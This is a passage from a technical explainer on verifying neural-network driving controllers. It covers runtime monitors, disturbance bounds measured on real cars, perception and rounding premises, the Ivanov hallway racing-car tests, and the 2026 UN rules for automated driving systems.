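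In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) examined how often such conditions hold in simulated driving with Autoware, a full open-source driving system that also runs on real vehicles. Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove that a simplified model reaches points along a planned path, with no other car involved, then checked the proof's conditions on recordings of 163 simulated driving tasks in Tokyo's Shinjuku district. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, 84 per cent of the recorded stretches met all the conditions in a simple simulator and 77 per cent in a more detailed one. Every stretch that met them reached its point.

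The proof covered about four fifths of the driving. With a tolerance of 5 cm, the shares fell to 64 and 44 per cent. Some stretches failed because the recorded acceleration exceeded the model's limit of 1.5 m/s², although the software is supposed to keep its commands within 1 m/s². Ishii excluded 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in the other because planning or control had failed and produced no recordings, so the true coverage is somewhat lower. The checks also ran after the drives, and a monitor that intervened in a fifth of all driving would be hard to use in practice.

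### A fallback that works

Monitors and shields both require a proof about the fallback instead of the network. If the fallback fails, the guarantee no longer holds, however good the network is.

Suppose the proof assumes that the own car can brake at 5 m/s², and the car follows at 36 m, which the condition permits. The front car brakes fully. The own car reacts after 1 s, but worn brakes or a patch of ice limit its braking to 3 m/s². It hits the front car after 4.4 s, with a difference in speed of about 42 km/h, even though the monitor worked correctly. An engineer should therefore choose b from the worst brakes and road for which the certificate is meant to hold, and accept the longer gaps.

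Small errors can break a badly designed envelope. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) describes a robot that can only drive towards a wall and may choose any speed that does not take it past the wall before its next decision. With exact arithmetic, this is safe forever. But once the robot is at the wall, the slightest error in its speed pushes it through. Braking earlier does not help, because further small errors can carry it the rest of the way. Letting the robot reverse solves the problem, because every state then has a command that stays safe despite the error.

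Teuber and colleagues found the same weakness in an earlier proof for cruise control with continuous acceleration commands. They repaired the envelope, tested the network with a bounded error added to its output, and chose number formats for the car's processor that keep the rounding error within that bound. The second highway network could have a related problem because its model sets both guaranteed and hardest braking to exactly 5 m/s², so a brake that delivers 4.99 m/s² falls outside the model.

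Monitors can also help with certificates that a verifier could not fully prove beforehand. The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks a learned certificate during operation, and only around the states the system reaches. It was demonstrated on one satellite approaching another. For a car whose barrier has uncertified regions, this would replace one large proof with many small ones, but a verified backup controller would still have to take over when a check fails.

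### Faster checks with learned reachable sets

The safe-distance condition is short because the cars drive in a line. There is no comparable formula for several cars changing lanes. A monitor can instead compute reachable sets for all of them while they drive, but this is slow. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports about 10 s per time step with the verification tool NNV, for one car with six state variables.

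They therefore trained a neural network to predict NNV's output. Given the range of commands and the current ranges of position, speed and the other variables, it returns the ranges after the next step. After training on a million examples, it took 0.1 s per step, about a hundredth of the time NNV took. Its verdict matched NNV's in all 100 scenarios with one car and all 100 with two.

This no longer proves safety, though, because the learned set is not guaranteed to contain every reachable state. On average, it covered 98.6 per cent of the area of NNV's position set after one step and 95.1 per cent after five. The missing 5 per cent may contain no reachable states, since NNV's sets are too large, but nobody has shown this, and an obstacle could be there. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can occasionally misjudge safety. By the sampling bound, 100 agreements out of 100 still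 allow a wrong verdict in 3 per cent of similar scenarios.

The fallback is a bigger weakness than the reachable sets. If the check fails, the car brakes at 3 m/s² with its wheels straight. The check covers only the next 1 s, but a car at 8 m/s, the upper end of the tested starting speeds, needs 2.7 s to stop at that rate. A command can therefore pass the check and still lead to a state from which the car cannot brake in time. Exact reachable sets would not fix this, because the check would still have to cover the whole stop, as the safe-distance condition does.

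Computation time is also still a problem. At 0.1 s per step, looking five steps ahead takes 0.5 s, but the car in the demonstration receives a new command every 0.2 s.

Sampling can restore part of the assurance. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats a learned safe set as only a candidate and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to work out how far to shrink it so that, with a chosen confidence, at most a chosen fraction of the states inside are unsafe. If that fraction is 0.1 per cent, up to one in a thousand states in the set could still lead to a crash, and the monitor would let the car enter those states.

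## Carrying the certificate over to a real car

All the certificates so far are about vehicle models. To apply one to a real car, an engineer needs one more premise: the car moves as the model predicts, apart from a deviation that stays within the disturbance bound. In the notation of the first section,

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)) + w_t, with w_t in W

where w_t is the deviation at step t and W is the set of deviations the proof allows for. The proof can't supply this premise, because it works only with the equations. It has to come from measurements on the car.

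### From recorded drives to a disturbance bound

In the path-tracking example, every 0.01 rad/s of unexplained turning rate at 10 m/s adds 0.1 m to the tracking tube on each side. The Nissan described earlier needs about 8.1° of steering to hold a 23 m circle at 35 km/h. The kinematic model predicts a turning rate of 0.51 rad/s at that angle, but the car turns at only 0.42 rad/s. Covering the difference of 0.09 rad/s takes about 0.9 m of tube on each side, slightly more than the 0.85 m available in the example's lane.

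The engineer can find the bound as follows:

1. Decide where deviations enter the model, for example as an error in the turning rate and another in the speed.
2. Drive the car and record its commands and its motion.
3. Compute the sets of states the model predicts for each drive, and enlarge the disturbance bound until every recorded state lies in the set for its moment.
4. Prove the property again with the new bound.
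5. Repeat for other loads, tyres and road surfaces.

A model that passes step 3 is reachset-conformant to the recordings. If the proof in step 4 fails, the engineer can lower the permitted speed, choose a more accurate model or retrain the network.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) turns step 3 into a linear program. The engineer supplies the model and the places where disturbances can enter, and the program computes a limit for each disturbance. For every recorded run, some disturbances within these limits must reproduce the measurements. Subject to this condition, the program minimizes the size of the predicted sets.

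Reachset conformance checks each moment separately, which can be too weak for a car with a feedback controller. Suppose that in the model, a gust pushes the car 10 cm to the left or right of the centre, and the car stays there. On the road, the gust pushes the car 10 cm to one side, then across to 10 cm on the other side. With the steering fixed, both cars are 10 cm left or right of the centre at each step, so the predicted sets contain every recording. If the controller instead steers back by 10 cm after the first step, the modelled car returns to the centre, but the real one ends up 20 cm away.

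A stricter check, simulation conformance, avoids this problem by comparing single steps. It starts the model from each measured state, applies the recorded command and requires the disturbance bound to cover the difference between the model's prediction and the next measured state. If every step passes, the whole drive is a possible run of the model, whichever controller produced it. Lyapunov and barrier proofs need this kind of bound because they also proceed from one moment to the next.

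The stricter check needs accurate sensors. If each heading measurement can be off by 0.1°, the turning rate computed from two measurements 0.1 s apart can be off by 0.035 rad/s, which alone would widen the tube by 35 cm. Using measurements 1 s apart reduces this error tenfold but may average out short disturbances.

### One bound for many conditions

The number of combinations of road and load conditions grows quickly. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a car brake on a bench at different temperatures, with dry, wet and corroded surfaces. Even a coarse division of these conditions gives 96 combinations. They instead identified one disturbance set from six braking runs, and the predicted sets also contained two runs they had held back.

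A single set for all road conditions is convenient because the car doesn't have to detect which condition it is in, although the set is wider than necessary when conditions are good. Separate sets for dry and wet roads would allow narrower tubes, but the certificate would then depend on detecting a wet road in time.

The bound also depends on software outside the network. When the researchers doubled a gain in the brake's pressure controller, pressure built up faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 s the old sets no longer covered the response. They used a linear program to update the set from one new run, which raised the allowance for torque error from 0.27 to 0.73 in the model's units. Until new data exist, they suggest enlarging the set by engineering judgement, which gives no statistical guarantee.

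### Why recordings are not enough

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) points out that engineers can check conformance for the samples they have but cannot prove it in general. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the consequence for a planned drive that passes through a combination of state and command with no recording nearby. Two cars could behave identically in every recorded situation, yet at that combination one could swerve left and the other could swerve right by the same distance. The recordings fit both cars, so a sound method has to cover both. Since the swerve can be of any size, the method must either predict an unboundedly wide set or decline to certify the drive.

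Their proof concerns a fixed sequence of commands, but a feedback controller that enters unrecorded states has the same problem.

The solution is to assume a limit on how fast the model error can change from one situation to the next. Suppose the recorded error is 0.01 rad/s at 5° of steering, and the engineer knows that it changes by at most 0.005 rad/s per degree. At 8°, with everything else equal, the error is then at most 0.025 rad/s. Recordings cannot establish such a limit for situations nobody has recorded. For example, a limit that fits gentle driving may be badly wrong once the tyres saturate. The limit therefore has to come from another source, such as physical equations whose constants lie in known ranges. Recordings can still refute it, for instance if the errors at 5° and 6° differ by 0.02 rad/s and sensor noise cannot explain the difference.

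In Huang and colleagues' tests on two benchmark systems, methods that relied on calibration data alone could keep predicting narrow sets after the true trajectory had left them. Their method did not certify those drives, and for a car, withholding a certificate is safer than relying on a wrong prediction.

### Statistical bounds on the gap

If nobody can rule out a larger deviation, an engineer can still bound how often one occurs. For a linear program with d limits and n recorded runs, scenario theory shows that a new run conforms with a probability of at least

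1 − d/(n + 1)

on average over repetitions of the whole procedure. The brake study identified six limits from six runs, so its guarantee is only 1 − 6/7, or 14 per cent. That both held-back runs fitted is encouraging, but Lützow and colleagues say themselves that useful guarantees need many more tests. An average guarantee of 99 per cent with six limits takes 599 runs.

A stronger version of the bound gives a confidence for the particular model being used. With five limits and 500 runs, we can be more than 99.9999 per cent confident that a new run has at least a 95 per cent probability of conforming. Raising that probability to 98 per cent takes about 1,160 runs. In the linear-program study, Lützow and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated pendulum 5 per cent longer than its model. At 99 per cent confidence, up to 24 of their 2,400 repetitions could have fallen below the bound, but only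 five did.

Conformal prediction reaches a similar guarantee by ranking runs. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) scores each run by its largest prediction error, measured in standard deviations. If 99 calibration runs and a new run come from the same conditions, the new run has at most a 1 per cent chance of scoring higher than all the others. Sets wide enough for the largest calibration score therefore have at least a 99 per cent chance of covering the new run.

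A score from one run reflects only the commands sent in that run. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) therefore defines the score of a planning problem as the worst deviation over all command sequences that solve the problem on the model. Driving every such sequence is impossible, so the method approximates the score with a finite number of them.

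Another refinement lets the bound vary with the state and the command, so it can be tight in a car park and wide in a fast bend. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives such a bound, which holds with a stated probability, but it again depends on limits on how fast the functions can change. An earlier paper, *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024), measures the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator. Its result carries over to a car only if the simulator closely resembles the real world.

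A bound that has to cover every outlier can make the predicted sets much too wide. For linear models, *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the disturbance into a bounded part and a random part with a bell-shaped distribution. The method starts from a deliberately generous estimate of both parts and uses recorded data to shrink it. The resulting sets are narrower, but they contain the true state with high probability, not with certainty.

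All these guarantees assume that future drives resemble the recorded ones. A thousand runs on a dry test track in August do not cover driving on a January morning. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version that tolerates some difference between calibration and deployment, but someone has to specify how large the difference can be. Steps within one drive are also not independent samples. An hour of driving recorded a hundred times a second contains 360,000 steps, but if the road was wet throughout, they provide no data on dry roads.

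Certificates that had no time limit also gain one when their premises hold only with some probability. Suppose each 10-second stretch of driving has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying within the disturbance bound. An hour has 360 stretches, so on average the car breaks the bound about once every three hours. It may well stay in its lane when that happens, but the invariant-set proof no longer guarantees it.

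### A model racing car in real hallways

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, verified networks that steer a model racing car through a hallway, then used them to drive the car. The work is old for the field, but it compares proofs with real driving more directly than most.

The kinematic vehicle model had position, heading and speed as its state and a wheelbase of 0.45 m. Constant throttle gave a top speed of about 2.4 m/s, and the network could steer by up to 15° either way. At top speed and full steering, the lateral acceleration is 0.35 g, so by the half-friction rule the model is valid on floors with a friction coefficient of at least 0.7.

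The network's only input came from a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 1,081 directions, here up to 5 m. A second model calculated each reading from the car's position and heading, as the distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the shortest line to the wall. Readings from rays almost parallel to a wall are hard to bound because turning the car by 1° can change a reading from 4.3 m to 4.8 m when the wall is 0.75 m away. Near a corner, a ray may hit any of several walls, so the verifier has to follow every case.

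To keep this manageable, the networks used only 21, 41 or 61 of the rays. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh units and sent a new command ten times a second. Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks on the two models with reinforcement learning, using DDPG and its more stable successor, TD3.

The tool Verisig had to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the hallway stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s, long enough to take one right-angled turn. It split the strip into pieces 0.5 cm wide, or narrower where the proof failed. It verified ten of the twelve networks with 21 rays, taking 1.1 to 6.4 hours per piece on average. With 41 rays, it verified 98 of 100 pieces for one smaller network and did not finish for the larger one. With 61 rays, it did not finish for either network.

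Each of the twelve networks with 21 rays then drove the real car ten times in the same hallway with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with none covered. The table groups the networks by how finely Verisig had to split the strip and counts the runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

| Networks | Reflective surfaces covered | Hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified in 0.5 cm pieces | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
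| Three verified in 0.2 cm pieces | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Two not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The verified networks crashed in 10 of 100 runs even in the covered hallway, although the certificate guaranteed no crashes, with a margin of 0.3 m. Ivanov and colleagues see a strong correlation between verification and safe driving there, but the two unverified networks did at least as well. The width of the pieces seems more informative. The seven networks that Verisig could verify in wide pieces react less to small changes in their input, and they did better in the unmodified hallway. However, six of the seven were trained with TD3, so the training method may explain the difference.

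The main problem was faulty laser readings, not the vehicle model. A laser ray that hits a shiny surface at an angle can bounce away, making the scanner report open space where there is a wall. The other rays were accurate, with more than 90 per cent of readings within 5 cm of the prediction. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays around the turn in simulation, four of the networks drove safely in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of runs. In the unmodified hallway, the same four had driven safely in 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of ten runs.

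The proof would still have failed with a larger disturbance bound. A lost ray can read 5 m when the wall is 1 m away, and if the bound allows errors of 4 m in several rays, the network could steer almost anywhere. Ivanov and colleagues tried without success to train networks that withstand lost rays. A filter that detects implausible readings might help, but the certificate would then need a bound on the filter's error.

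### Rounding

Many proofs also treat the network's calculations as exact, but the car's processor rounds after almost every operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add in different orders can therefore compute different commands from the same weights and inputs, and a verifier that checks only one order may miss an unsafe command.

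Small processors often use fixed-point numbers, which keep a set number of binary digits after the point. Keeping eight digits and dropping the rest causes an error of up to 0.0039. A weight of 1,000, which Plessen's training can produce, multiplies this error to up to 3.9 at a hidden unit, enough to move the unit's output from 0 to almost 1. With 16 digits, the error at the hidden unit is at most 0.015.

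Teuber and colleagues use the safety proof to choose the number format. Once they have proved the network safe for every error up to a limit δ, a tool called Daisy searches for an efficient number format that keeps the rounding error within δ.

For their robot in front of a wall, which may now reverse, the proof tolerates an error of 0.25 in the speed command, so numbers of at most 17 bits are enough. One evaluation then takes 30 clock cycles, compared with 68 at 32 bits. For a cruise-control network with 256 neurons, the proof tolerates an error of 1.0 in the acceleration command, but Daisy still needed 31 or 32 bits for each number, and one evaluation took 567 cycles, the same as with 32 bits throughout. Allowing for the error raised this network's verification time from 2 to 9 minutes.

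The limit δ can cover rounding errors, actuator errors or both, so the engineer has to divide it between them. If rounding errors are allowed to reach the full 1.0, no margin is left for brakes that deliver slightly less than commanded.

When a network chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating, a tiny error can switch the command if two outputs are almost equal. The proof therefore has to show that both commands are safe wherever such a switch can happen. Teuber and colleagues proved this for a cruise-control network with errors of up to 0.01.

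### Timing

At 100 MHz, 567 cycles take less than 6 microseconds, but the rest of the car is much slower. On the brake test bench, the hydraulic unit had a dead time of 0.14 s. The safe-distance proof can account for this delay if the engineer adds 0.14 s to the reaction time, which lengthens the gap needed to hold a speed of 30 m/s by 4.2 m. For a reachability proof, the vehicle model must include the delay.

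Irregular timing is a separate problem. If a proof assumes a new command every 0.1 s and the computer occasionally takes 0.2 s, the car holds an old command for longer than the proof allows. Engineers should measure the longest interval between commands under full load and prove the property for every interval up to that length. The safe-distance proof already covers intervals of up to T seconds.

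### Checking the model while driving

Since recordings cannot cover every situation, the car should keep checking the premise on the road. At each step, a monitor predicts the next state and compares it with the measured one to get the deviation w_t. If the deviation leaves W, the certificate no longer applies, even if the car is still in its lane. A monitor that only checks the controller's commands, like those in the previous section, can miss this, because every command may be correct even though the car no longer behaves like the model.

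The alarm comes only after the deviation has begun, but there is often time to react. Suppose the path-tracking proof allows for a disturbance of 0.03 rad/s, so the tube extends 0.3 m to either side. On a patch of ice, the disturbance doubles to 0.06 rad/s while the car is at the worst corner of the tube. The lateral error grows to 0.33 m after half a second and 0.38 m after a second, and continues toward 0.6 m. An alarm threshold below 0.03 rad/s would give more time to react but cause more false alarms.

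Slowing down is usually the best first response. With linear tyres, the extra steering a car needs in a given bend grows with the square of its speed, and the effect of a steering error on the turning rate grows in proportion to speed. Halving the speed therefore cuts the deviation to an eighth, from 0.09 to about 0.01 rad/s on the 23 m circle. The car then needs a certificate for the lower speed as well.

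A broken actuator can change the car too much for this to be enough. Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) caution in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* that model-based guarantees may not hold after a sudden failure, because the old equations no longer describe the car. Before each manoeuvre, their monitor instead predicts how far the damaged car will stray from its path.

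Researchers simulated 33,300 runs of a research vehicle with four separately driven and steered wheels, using road shapes measured in Braunschweig and randomly weakened actuators. They trained a small network to use the manoeuvre, the road and the remaining strength of each actuator to predict a range for the vehicle's largest lateral deviation, and calibrated that range with conformal prediction. An average lane leaves the vehicle 0.675 m of room on each side. The car can rule out manoeuvres whose predicted deviation is too large, choose a gentler one or stop in its lane.

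An overall guarantee can hold even if the prediction often fails in the cases that matter. If nine in ten drives involve a healthy car and the prediction always holds for those, it can fail in half of all drives with a fault and still be right 95 per cent of the time. Reuter and colleagues therefore calibrate the prediction separately for different groups of cases. The method still relies on the car detecting the fault and estimating its severity correctly. Stopping in the lane also requires working brakes and some steering, so the engineer has to certify that manoeuvre too, using a disturbance bound measured on a damaged car.

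## Judging the safety claims that a certificate leaves unsupported

Once an engineer has measured a disturbance bound on the real car, a certificate supports some claims about that car, but it leaves many others unsupported, including most of those a passenger would care about.

### One certificate and ten claims

Take a parking controller with the following certificate. The values are invented, but they resemble those in the earlier examples.

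- Controller: a network with eight hidden units that sends a command every 0.1 s, and an output layer that limits steering to 40° and 20° per second.
- Vehicle model: the kinematic model with a wheelbase of 2.69 m, speeds up to 5 km/h, a friction coefficient of at least 0.3, and a small disturbance bound on speed and turning rate.
- Starting states: at rest with the wheels straight, the rear axle within 10 cm of a marked point and the heading within 1° of a stated direction.
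- Property: the middle of the rear axle stays within 0.3 m of the planned path, and the car ends up in the bay.
- Length of time: 30 s.

In the table, "under a premise" means the engineer can supply what is missing by measuring or checking something before the manoeuvre. "Unsupported" means the claim needs a new proof or a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Verdict | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
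| Never exceeds its steering rate | Supported for the commands | None |
| Reaches the bay from any start in this box, in the model | Supported | None |
| Reaches the bay from any start in this box, on the road | Under a premise | Deviations within the bound, correct position estimate |
| Stays within 0.3 m of the path, on the road | Under a premise | The same |
| Will not hit the parked cars beside the bay | Under a premise | A safe choice of waypoints |
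| Reaches the bay from 20 cm outside the box | Unsupported | States inside the certified set |
| Can hand over safely to another certified controller | Unsupported | Certified parts that remain safe when combined |
| Is safe on ice | Unsupported | Unchanged physics |
| Will not hit a pedestrian | Unsupported | Correct perception, other road users within assumed bounds |
| Is safer than a human driver | Unsupported | All of the above, and a measured comparison |

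To support the claim about parked cars, the path must leave more than 0.3 m of clearance, because the certificate limits the position of the rear axle and not of the bodywork. If the front bumper is 3.5 m ahead of the axle, a heading error of 5° moves it sideways by another 0.3 m. The path planner has to allow for both errors, and it needs the positions of the parked cars. The certificate also holds for a badly chosen path, so a controller that tracks its waypoints perfectly will hit a lamp post if they lead through one.

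The controller may well work when the car starts outside the box, but nobody has proved it. The software can measure the car's position first and refuse to start if the car is outside the box. This is less convenient, but it removes the problem as long as the measurement is right.

On ice, the kinematic model can be outside its valid range even at parking speed. At 5 km/h with the wheels turned 40°, the lateral acceleration is 0.6 m/s², but the half-friction rule allows only 0.49 m/s² on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1. A trailer would also invalidate the model, because the equations don't include one.

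The engineer has to assume a top speed for the pedestrian, much as the safe-distance proof assumes a maximum braking rate for the car in front. If the parking car reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 3 m/s², it travels 1.0 m and stops after just under 1 s. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.4 m in that time, so the car has to detect them about 2.5 m away. For a child running at 4 m/s, the detection distance is 4.9 m. Even then, one could prove at most that the car is standing still when they meet, since a pedestrian can walk into a stationary car.

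Two certified controllers can also be unsafe together. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the tyres can supply at most 4.9 m/s² of combined braking and cornering acceleration. A distance-keeping controller certified to brake at 4.5 m/s² and a path-tracking controller certified to corner at 2.4 m/s² each stay within that limit. If the car does both at once, it needs 5.1 m/s² and slides. Each proof is correct for a car that does only one of these, so the engineer has to certify the combination separately.

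### Attempts to supply the perception premise

The premise about perception is the hardest to supply, because no equation describes how a street looks to a camera. Researchers have tried several workarounds.

One way to judge a safety claim when the controller acts on an estimated state is to bound the error in the estimate. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) give the controller x + e instead of the true state x, and let the error e take any value within a stated bound at every moment. They then compute all states from which the worst sequence of errors could lead to a failure, so every state outside this set is safe as long as the error stays within the bound.

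Their first example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, which must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline for 20 s. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a short formula uses these estimates to steer. The bound on the network's error is based on its errors on test images from a flight simulator. If the bound covers 99.68 per cent of those errors, the aircraft provably stays on the runway. If it covers 99.7 per cent, the proof fails for the original steering constants but succeeds for some others.

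The error falls outside the bound on the remaining 0.32 per cent of images. The aircraft processes ten images a second, or 200 in a 20 s run. If these errors were independent, about 47 per cent of runs would include at least one. A single large error will rarely push an aircraft off the runway, but the proof does not cover a run that contains one.

Lin and colleagues also verified a small network that steers a rover around obstacles in the dark, while its position error grows by up to 0.1 m every second. They used the result to calculate how long the rover can safely drive before it has to switch on its headlights and correct its position. A car that loses satellite reception in a tunnel could use a similar limit. They also tested the optimiser that the network imitates with 10,000 random runs from each state. These runs missed many unsafe states, probably because random errors seldom combine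 in the worst possible way. However, their verification method needs a grid over all state variables, so it suits the kinematic model but not the 16-state one.

If no fixed bound is credible, conformal prediction can supply one that holds with a stated probability. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) does this for a one-tenth-scale racing car with the same vehicle equations as the hallway car in the previous section. A network and a filter use 21 laser readings to estimate the car's distance from its path and its heading error. The estimation errors are largest near the corner, so the method divides the hallway into regions with separate bounds. It uses 1,000 runs to choose the regions and another 1,000 to set the bounds.

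With 95 per cent confidence, the car stays about 21 cm from the walls during one 5-second turn. The proof took roughly 210 hours for a simple controller that always steers fully left or fully right. In 2,000 further runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 97.5 per cent of the time, so the bounds were slightly wider than necessary.

A 95 per cent chance that a proof's conditions hold is low for everyday driving. For someone who parks four times a day, the conditions would fail about once every five days. A hallway with new glass doors would also need new calibration runs.

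A controller that steers directly from images has no separate position estimate whose error an engineer could bound, so the proof has to cover the images themselves. A slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, so bounding the change in each pixel doesn't help much. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) therefore divide the scene into objects and express each object's rotation and shift within the image as a function of the state. From this they compute bounds on every pixel, recombine the objects and pass the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion.

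The resulting sets are guaranteed to contain every reachable state, provided the real images follow the stated geometry. The tests used simple simulated tasks, such as a pole on a cart, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Bounding the 100 by 100 images for a two-link arm took 26 s per time step. Estornell and colleagues say that real scenes would need further guarantees about the gap between simulation and reality. Street scenes would also need a cut-out for every object that might appear, and these cut-outs would not include an unexpected pedestrian.

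Another option is to train a second network to generate the camera images. The network in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates them from the state, for example the distance to the car ahead and the speed. It replaces the camera in the proof, so a verifier can trace a set of states through the generated images to the controller's commands. Training puts most weight on the pixels that affect the controller and penalises generated images that lead to a different command from the real ones.

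In the driving test, a car in the CARLA simulator approached a stopped vehicle, starting 6 to 8 m away at 6 to 6.4 m/s. It had to stop within 2 s, without a collision and at most 3.5 m from the vehicle. After 800 s of computation, the method had left 56 per cent of the starting set undecided. The 44 per cent it decided includes states from which it proved that the car fails. In all four test problems, most of the excess size of the reachable sets came from the generator and the controller rather than the equations of motion.

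Geng, Li and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the loop with generated images. In the braking test, that loop deviated from the loop with the simulator's camera by an average of 4.5 per cent of each state variable's range. The method therefore replaces the assumption that the camera network is right with the assumption that the generated images are close enough, which is easier to test but still unproved.

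### How far the proofs are from commercial networks

The controller in that braking test has about 37,000 parameters and takes in a 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image. It is already far larger than Plessen's parking network, which has 66 parameters, and has many more inputs than the networks in the 2026 competition, which had at most 12.

Manufacturers rarely publish the size of the networks in their cars. Networks that interpret several camera streams commonly have tens of millions of parameters, and the largest driving models have billions. A billion-parameter network would be 27,000 times the size of the braking controller. Eight one-megapixel cameras supply about 870 times as many pixels per frame as the braking controller receives.

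Faster verifiers would narrow this gap but not close it, because someone also has to write down the property to be proved. Proving that a network recognises every pedestrian requires a formula that determines which images contain a pedestrian, and if such a formula existed, the car could use it instead of the network.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by using the large network only for perception and steering with a small network that they can certify. The proof then covers everything after the position estimate. A car that uses one large network from camera to steering has no small controller to certify. A runtime monitor can still check the network's commands, but the monitor also relies on perception to measure distances.

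### What safety rules require beyond a proof

Three industry standards deal with the wider problem. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun. It requires manufacturers to search for unknown dangerous situations as well as deal with known ones. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test them. UL 4600 covers the safety case for an autonomous product as a whole, which is a structured argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence.

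A parking certificate addresses few of the questions in ISO 21448, because a controller can behave exactly as proved while acting on wrong information about its surroundings. The certificate fits more naturally into a safety case, as evidence for one claim about one component.

International law now takes the same approach. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the driving system's life. They must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and road trials. They must also keep monitoring and reporting performance after the cars go on sale, and each car must record safety-relevant data.

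UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

The rules come as a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both rely on a safety case instead of fixed test procedures. A manufacturer can therefore include a mathematical proof in its evidence, but the proof does not guarantee approval. The manufacturer still has to show how the proof supports the claim that the whole system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

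That comparison is open to interpretation. A proposed amendment to the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they define such a driver, without treating any one method as better than the others. "Safer than a human driver" therefore means little until the manufacturer specifies the driver, the roads and the measure of safety. A path-tracking proof supports the claim only to the extent that poor path tracking causes accidents.

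UN News reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. An April 2026 proposal on the UN Regulation, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let authorities run confirmatory tests virtually, though those tests should stay within what the simulation tools can represent. A proof on a kinematic model relies on equations, as a simulation does, so an assessor would probably want the same evidence that the equations match the car. The conformance measurements described in the previous section could supply it. By that standard, a proof about parking on dry asphalt would not count as evidence for driving on ice.

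The EU's type-approval rules have similar requirements. *AVS #6*, the simulation company Claytex's account of the draft EU rule for self-driving vehicles, describes a list of nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Most testing happens in simulation because no one can drive every scenario, and real tests provide the data to validate the simulation.

The new UN rules would not cover many of the controllers in the earlier sections if a driver supervised them. Inside Global Tech notes that these rules begin at SAE Level 3, where the car drives itself in some conditions and the driver may look away. Cruise control and lane keeping have separate rules. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which EUR-Lex publishes as part of EU law, includes an annex on the credibility of simulation tools.

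The details are not yet settled. The UN working group meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists SOTIF, the careful-driver comparison and end-to-end systems on its agenda. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they are a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

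### Whether a narrow certificate helps or misleads

A narrow certificate can remove a whole class of faults. The output layer described earlier prevents jumps in the steering command whatever the network's weights, so engineers can stop testing for that fault and check only the code and the actuator. A reachability proof likewise rules out every failure of the modelled loop from any state in the starting box, including rare failures that a thousand random runs might miss.

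Writing the certificate also makes assumptions explicit. Because Prebet and colleagues had a precise model to compare with the simulator, they discovered that the simulator's brake command could speed the car up. In the hallway tests by Ivanov and colleagues, the proof covered the network and the vehicle equations, which made it easier to trace the crashes to faulty laser readings. Without the proof, the network would have been an equally plausible cause.

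The word "certified" can mislead people who apply it to more than the proof covers. When the hallway's reflective surfaces were covered, the verified networks did no better than the unverified ones. A buyer who knew only which networks were formally verified would have expected those to be safer.

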